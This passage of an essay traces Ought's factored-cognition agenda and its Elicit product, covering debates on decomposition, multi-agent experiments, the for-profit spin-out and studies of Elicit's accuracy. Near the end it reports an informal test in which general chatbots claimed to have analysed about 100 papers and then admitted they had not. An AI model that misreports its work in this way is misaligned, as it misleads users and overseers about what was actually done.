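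Wei Dai, another frequent writer on alignment, was sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth too confident. He pointed out that economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume their members have different interests, so it was unclear what would go wrong among copies with the same interests and unlimited free labour. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

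Shah's best argument was that developers can use much more elaborate procedures than organisations can. An organisation has to teach a new way of working to every employee, but developers who use the same model throughout a system only need to establish it once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if so much depended on such procedures, they should be central to the proposals and researchers should urgently test them on people. He credited some of Ought's work with coming close to this.

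The two also disagreed about the effect of size. If each copy can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ members. Shah thought a bureaucracy that large could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth said that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and wanted a reason to expect the trend to reverse.

Finally, Shah argued that outsiders impose rules on large organisations that would not apply to an AI system. Another commenter wondered whether process-based supervision would itself impose such a rule by requiring every step to be transparent. Shah thought developers would be more careful with their feedback than outsiders are with the rules they impose on bureaucracies.

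By the end, Shah's and Wentworth's views were closer than the post had suggested. Shah imagined that a group of copies of himself would do much better than one, given time to develop a procedure. Wentworth thought a group of copies of himself would basically do fine, mainly because it wouldn't end up using very many of them. He also thought a small team of copies would do much better than he did alone.

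Byun, posting as jungofthewon, said people could play an "endless and uninteresting game" of finding real-world examples for and against factorization. She preferred to discuss how alignment researchers should learn from results, for instance by recording their predictions in advance. Wentworth objected that everyday life provides far more evidence than experiments do, with far less effort. His examples show that splitting up thinking often fails when people try it, but they are less relevant to Shah's point on procedures, because no company employs thousands of copies of one worker.

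In the AMA, Stuhlmüller acknowledged that some of the early experiments had failed. But Ought had found it hard to tell whether it should have simplified the task further or whether the method itself didn't work, and its findings seemed "brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". Later, having a product made it easier to choose tasks. This explanation is fair, but it also means that the experiments provided little support for factored cognition. In a later comment, Stuhlmüller raised the same question about negative results on debate, a method in which a judge decides between two opposing arguments. He wondered how much those results were due to the judge's limited view and how much to design details that researchers could change.

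One participant asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit. Byun (jungofthewon) wasn't sure, but said Wentworth had implied that new researchers were interested. Stuhlmüller named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. He also mentioned Selection-Inference, a technique in which a language model alternates between selecting relevant facts and drawing an inference from them.

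### Tests with language models

Ought published its own results five months after the AMA, in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes how a developer can improve a program made of many language-model calls. The developer runs a simple version on papers with known answers, finds the step that failed, splits or repairs it, and tries again. Starting from the method then used in Elicit, Ought raised accuracy from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial and from 53% to 70% at reporting how well participants kept to their treatment. On questions about language-processing papers, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

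The details are less favourable to decomposition. On the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo, the final program was right 98% of the time, while a short script that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was right 94% of the time, a difference of about two of the 48 trials in the test. The part of the program that copied the researchers' own reasoning, by identifying each group in the trial and asking whether it had received a placebo, contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question of every paragraph. On the other two tasks, the gains came from selecting paragraphs better and adding worked examples to the prompt.

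Reppert and colleagues said their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model make better use of long papers. They described nearly all existing decompositions, and to some extent their own, as fairly simple. A human developer with access to the correct answers designed the team's decompositions, so the results don't show that a system could divide an unfamiliar problem by itself.

Later researchers have compared split systems with single models much more broadly. The split systems usually consist of several "agents", copies of a model that can use tools and take many steps. Their tasks are generally much larger than Ought's single-paragraph questions, so the comparisons test splitting in general more than strict factored cognition.

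In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

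Whether the parts of a task depend on one another also explains much of the pattern in newer results. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, draw a task as a network, with a link wherever one step needs information from another. A "bridge" is a link whose removal would cut the network in two, which makes it a natural place to divide the work. They compared a single agent with three existing ways of splitting tasks and with their own method, SAIGE, which creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge. The scores with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were:

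| Type of task | Single agent | Best existing split method | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 77.11 | 73.09 | 75.10 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 54.06 | 52.27 | 53.25 |
| Research reports | 52.75 | 54.18 | 55.67 |
| Everyday assignments | 62.25 | 67.18 | 74.36 |

Splitting lowered performance on the tightly connected programming tasks and raised it on the others. The gain on everyday assignments suggests that the 45% figure is not a general limit. Research reports are the closest of the four to Elicit's work, so the gain there is mildly encouraging for Ought. SAIGE's near-parity on programming is less encouraging, because SAIGE avoids most of the usual loss by leaving connected work with one agent. This keeps the most tightly connected reasoning inside a single model, where Ought least wanted it.

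Anchan and Sen (2026) came close to repeating Ought's relay with machines in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, an experiment on bookkeeping. They gave a small open-weight model ledgers of up to 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the model had to remember the amounts. In one setup, a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the relay, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next, listing the balance, any amounts on hold and the last 12 transactions. The instructions asked for about 300 tokens, but notes written under that instruction averaged 183 in separate measurements.

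| Transactions | Single agent: correct final balance | Relay: correct final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The explanation is a trade-off. If step *t* fails with probability ε*ₜ*, a chain of *L* steps succeeds with probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε*_L*),

assuming that the failures are independent. For the single agent, ε grew with the length of the conversation, from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. A fresh agent starts with a short conversation, but each handover may lose something. Splitting wins once the errors it avoids outweigh those it adds, which Anchan and Sen estimated would happen at about ten transactions. They did not test ledgers that short.

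The relay's advantage supports Shah's argument, since the designers had decided in advance what the note would contain and every agent followed the same procedure. But the relay also had a version of the 41-player bug. Some transactions charged a percentage of the current balance, so one wrong balance in a note made later charges wrong too. The relay's error rate on those charges rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth.

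Anchan and Sen also collected results at both extremes. Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as a relay if it makes perfect use of everything it has read, because a summary can't contain more information than the original. Meyerson and colleagues divided a puzzle into a million single moves, had several agents vote on each, and finished without an error. No single agent comes close to that, but the puzzle's moves were unusually easy to separate.

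Who divides the task also matters. On a set of financial problems with long price tables, Jwalapuram and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 by using a decomposition designed by an expert. Systems that tried to devise their own decomposition gained at most 6.6 points. One reason, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that the dependencies become fully clear only after the work is finished, so a system has to guess where to divide it. Dividing a task remains much harder to automate than doing the small tasks that follow.

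*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reports that, across five benchmarks and three sizes of model, stronger models benefited less from shorter contexts, and their performance fell more when a handover lost information. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) found that small models can be enough once the work is divided well. Its method gives the predictable parts of a task to ordinary code and only the rest to a language model. Nine models, from a very small one to one of the most capable, scored identically on the divided sub-tasks. On the one task that could not be divided, the score still depended on the strength of the model.

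## Building a product as a way to do alignment research

Ought could have kept testing decomposition in experiments without offering anyone a tool. Most technical alignment work in 2022 consisted of papers and theoretical blog posts about problems researchers expected from more powerful AI. One participant asked why Ought thought its approach was better than "working straight on alignment".

Stuhlmüller thought different teams should try different things, and that building a product happened to suit Ought's agenda. A system built from reasoning steps that people endorse needs people who care about good reasoning and want to use it on hard problems. He doubted Ought would have built a product if it had been working on another well-known alignment problem, how to elicit the knowledge stored in a model. He added that the team liked building things and learned faster that way.

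Users also gave Ought real tasks to study, which its early experiments had lacked. Stuhlmüller suspected that choosing the right task was an underrated obstacle for many alignment researchers. He expected that alignment research would eventually have to move from theory to practice. Researchers could work out the theory first and apply it later, or develop theory and working systems together so that each constrained the other. He wanted some groups to take the second approach, especially if advanced AI was coming soon.

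Ought's most ambitious reason for building Elicit was to influence other developers. Ought argued that alignment researchers already knew many things to avoid but lacked alternatives that were both safer than the usual methods and competitive with them. Ought wanted Elicit to prove that such an alternative could exist, so that others would adopt the design "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". This reason requires much more of the product than the others do, because a modest tool can supply researchers with tasks and feedback but won't persuade competitors to change how they build AI.

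Stuhlmüller acknowledged that an impressive research demonstration might be useless to customers, and that the features they wanted most might teach Ought nothing about alignment. The best fix for a product problem might sometimes be a larger model. He also worried about applying the "decomposition hammer" too widely, although finding out where decomposition helps was part of the research. He thought combining product work with research had done more good than harm so far, but he could easily imagine the opposite for another team. He expected Ought would find it harder to make good choices if it were a for-profit.

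### Whether Elicit counted as alignment research

Some people outside Ought doubted that Elicit had much to do with alignment. Before the AMA, one Forum reader wrote that Ought had won early endorsements for testing Christiano's ideas and had since turned to a product that seemed "really cool" but not very related to those ideas.

Stuhlmüller replied that Elicit was connected to alignment in two ways. It tested whether decomposition could keep up with end-to-end training as models improved, and it made AI more useful for work such as AI policy. For the second, he cited Cotra's argument that if people get as much help as possible from each generation of models, they will have better forecasts and advice when the next one arrives. Another reader defended Elicit by analogy with engineering, where some serious conceptual problems never come up in practice and some sound ideas prove unworkable.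 The reader argued that building something would show which alignment problems people had exaggerated or overlooked.

Cotra's argument depends partly on who gets the help. When Ought summarised its theory of change in April 2022, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought accepted that Elicit might contribute something to capabilities, but argued that if it were useful enough to matter there, it should also be very useful for safety. Ought said it would favour safety researchers in its work, but admitted that it was not yet doing this very well.

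A user commenting on Ought's progress report that spring found Elicit far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, the opposite of what Ought hoped for. This was because much alignment work appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Elicit didn't seem to cover. The user more or less stopped trying after a few searches found nothing. This is only one person's experience, but a tool that searches academic papers gives the most help to fields that publish them.

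The reader who had asked about capabilities also wondered whether Ought should care less about commercial success and more about designing safe systems. Ought answered that it was a nonprofit with no obligation to succeed commercially, and that it would pursue commercial success only as far as this furthered aligned reasoning. It still thought a widely adopted product would be the best outcome.

### From grants to investors

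Grants had paid for most of this. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Ought had received $5 million from the Future Fund, over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. More than half of this money came from the Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

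When someone asked how Elicit would support itself, Byun said Ought was experimenting with donations from researchers who used it. She said Ought might also launch more commercial spin-off products, such as an application programming interface (API) that would let research organisations run Elicit on their own documents.

FTX went bankrupt that November, three months after the AMA. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Neither Ought's statement on its later reorganisation nor Elicit's funding announcements mention what happened to the $5 million.

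In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Ought sold its intellectual property to the company and transferred most of its staff. Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, three board members with no stake in the new company, decided to make the sale. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation.

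The board gave two reasons for the sale. A company could raise money and grow, which the board considered the best way to pursue Ought's mission, and Ought's shares in Elicit made the sale financially prudent. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

Elicit initially raised $9 million, about as much as all the grants on the Forum's 2022 list combined. The venture capital firm Fifty Years led the investment, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also invested. In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, and said it would expand beyond academic research into decision-making across industries.

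Elicit also introduced paid subscriptions. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) describes a free version for students and casual users and two paid subscriptions, with the tool for systematic reviews available only in the more expensive one. Limiting the most thorough process to those who paid most matters because Ought had wanted to make good reasoning affordable for people without expertise or time.

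The spin-out solved a funding problem, but it also created the situation Stuhlmüller had warned about a year earlier. Although a public benefit corporation's directors may put its mission ahead of profit in a particular case, the company still needs customers, and customers pay for useful research tools whether or not anyone learns about alignment from them.

### Searching and reading papers

One participant asked how Ought could test whether Elicit helped researchers. The participant was "deeply suspicious of demos" and remembered IBM's disappointing Watson. Byun replied that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, up from about 1,500 in April. Users reported saving one to two hours a week. One had used Elicit to refine the questions in a dissertation proposal, and another had used it to find figures for a grant application on forest restoration.

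Ought had also asked users in February 2022 how they would feel if Elicit disappeared. Of those who responded, 45% said they would be "very disappointed", above the 40% that technology companies try to reach. People who had given up on Elicit had less reason to respond. Elicit grew to 200,000 monthly users at the spin-out and 400,000 in early 2025. By autumn 2026 it was advertising that over 5 million researchers trusted it, which is not a count of active users.

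Elicit was popular, but people in the thread questioned whether its results were complete and correct. One had searched in fields they knew and found that studies they expected were missing. Ought said that Elicit used data from Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and that Ought was working on adding other sources. Another person thought Elicit could easily extract the wrong number of participants from a paper without anyone noticing. Ought said users could flag wrong answers, contractors checked samples, and staff tested Elicit in their own research. In April Ought had put the rate of misrepresentations at about 10%, which it called "obviously still unacceptable".

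Lau and Golder tested the search in February and March 2025. They entered the questions from four published or completed reviews of health research into Elicit and adjusted its screening criteria to match each review. Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and then screened them. The table compares its results with those of the original searches. Eligible studies include any that Elicit found but the original reviewers missed.

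| Review | Eligible studies | Among Elicit's 500 | Kept after Elicit's screening | Found by the original search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 27 | 16 | 56 |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 24 | 13 | 50 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 40 | 36 | 48 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 24 | 16 | 41 |

On average, Elicit ended up with 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Lau and Golder considered 90% the minimum for a systematic review. They were more impressed that 41.8% of the papers Elicit kept belonged in the reviews, compared with 7.55% of the records the original searches returned. That comparison is skewed in Elicit's favor because it counts Elicit's papers after screening but the original records before screening. Of the 500 papers Elicit first selected for each question, only about 5% to 8% were known to be eligible.

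Adding sources, as Ought had proposed in 2022, would have recovered few of the studies Elicit missed, because on average about 81% of them were already in Semantic Scholar. When screening papers, Elicit accepted nine published before 2015, although the instructions excluded them, and it accepted one copy of a duplicated paper but rejected the other. But it found 11 eligible studies that the original teams had missed, so Lau and Golder recommended it as a supplement to ordinary searches.

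Elicit explained each screening decision but not how it had chosen the 500 papers, so nobody could reproduce that step. This is a serious weakness in a product whose main attraction is that people can check its process. Researchers can correct a bad reason for rejecting a paper, but they have no way to notice if a paper was left out of the 500.

Elicit did better at taking information from papers it had been given, though the results depended on what researchers counted as correct:

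- Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries were wrong or different, but 45.7% left out something important. For the effects of the treatment, often what a reader most wants to know, 19 of the 20 entries were incomplete.
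- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, used 30 articles from three reviews. Elicit scored 92% on both precision (how much of what it extracted was right) and recall (how much of the right information it extracted). ChatGPT scored 91% and 89%, so the specialised product had only a small lead over a general one.
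- Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, wrote and refined 90 prompts for seven reviews. With 70 of them, Elicit was more than 87% accurate on the papers used to develop the prompts, but accuracy tended to fall on new papers.

Lagisz and colleagues, who had free access from the company, also repeated the extractions from different user accounts. The extracted values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations matched in 46% of cases and the stated reasoning in 30%. Two passages can support the same value, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. But someone who checks the reasoning behind one answer may learn little about how Elicit will reach the same answer next time.

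The company reports higher figures for Elicit, with extraction accuracy of 94% to 99% and abstract screening that catches 97% of eligible papers. In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit kept 81 of the 115 eligible papers that reached its screening, or 70%. The company has changed the product since then, and it expects people doing systematic reviews to start with papers they have found elsewhere. In July 2026 it also reported that Elicit beat five other search systems on BioASQ, a test based on papers that biomedical experts had chosen.

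Researchers who used Elicit in 2026 still treated it with caution. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* used it for a quick overview and planned conventional searches to extend the coverage. In *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, Elicit extracted the data and a person checked every item.

### Whether people reason better with it

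One participant in the AMA asked whether Elicit might strengthen confirmation bias by making it easier for people to find support for what they already believed, and whether that harm could outweigh the benefits. A tool can have this effect even when it is accurate.

Ought distinguished between people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident and people who look for it. For the first group, it wanted to make good reasoning at least as easy as one-sided searching. When a user opened a paper's details, Elicit looked for other papers that reached different conclusions. It also didn't rank papers higher for being widely cited, because Ought hoped to show work by less famous researchers. Ought thought its first users, professional researchers, were relatively unlikely to be biased by accident because they cared about careful reasoning. It expected Elicit to give people looking for one-sided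 evidence a slight advantage for the moment, but no more than other search tools would in the long run. It also expected better tools to make misleading arguments easier to expose.

Showing critiques is sensible, but it helps only if Elicit finds a critique and the user opens the details. The claim about researchers is weaker, because someone who cares about careful reasoning can still phrase a question so that the search favours the answer they expect.

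A randomised trial could have tested this by giving some people Elicit and comparing their conclusions with those of people without it. Ought had listed such a trial among its ideas in April 2022, and Byun said in the AMA that Ought would probably do a more formal evaluation at some point, perhaps of that kind. No randomised trial of Elicit appears to have been published. The company's current claim that Elicit saves up to 80% of the time spent on systematic reviews is based on researchers' reports. Lau and Golder mention a survey by Fenske and Otts of 323 graduate nursing students in 2023, in which 26% preferred Elicit to two standard databases, but this doesn't show that Elicit improved their reasoning.

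### What became of process supervision

Shortly after the spin-out, Elicit restated Ought's case for process supervision. It wanted to teach users to demand transparency, show other companies how to provide it, and persuade the developers of large models to support both. In the AMA, Ought had hoped that others would adopt its design out of self-interest. Elicit now expected to need regulation and self-regulation as well.

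Elicit used to follow a fixed sequence of searching, screening, extracting and writing. In spring 2025 the company began rebuilding it around agents that choose their own steps, and by 2026 it worked very differently. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Byun said it was hard to keep the process transparent without giving up the power of newer models. Too much fixed structure would conflict with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones. Stuhlmüller had described much the same risk in 2022.

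The company addressed this with a small programming language. The agent writes a program, for example to screen every paper in a collection and then extract data from each, and Elicit's software runs the program exactly as written. Byun said this guaranteed that the fifth document and the 9,999th would go through the same process.

Stuhlmüller illustrated the need for it with an informal test. He asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had actually analysed. He said the typical reply from a general model was an apologetic admission that it hadn't analysed 100. He blamed training that rewards convincing results. Stuhlmüller heads a competing company, but the failure he described is the one Ought had predicted for systems judged by their output.

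His conclusion was more modest than Ought's had been in 2022. He thought it was "still open" whether the solution lay in better checks on results or on the process. He said all the models were trained on outcomes, and companies like his were trying to patch the problem one level up. Elicit's language ensures that each step runs, but not that the model performs it well or for the reasons it gives. Elicit has therefore kept Ought's decomposition while relying on models trained in the way Ought had hoped to avoid.

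Academics are still Elicit's largest group of customers, but the podcast's host said the company also worked with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, on tasks from ranking drug targets to defending prices. Ought planned in 2022 that from 2025 onwards Elicit would support any task that involved evidence, arguments, plans or decisions. Elicit now has the API that Byun had suggested, and other companies' agents can use Elicit through it.

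Stuhlmüller saw some signs that large developers were moving in the same direction, and mentioned a workflow feature from Anthropic, though he hadn't followed it closely. Customers who need every document processed give developers a commercial reason to offer such features, much as Ought had hoped. But a developer can add a workflow feature without changing how it trains the underlying model. Stuhlmüller also didn't claim that Elicit's example had prompted Anthropic to build its feature.
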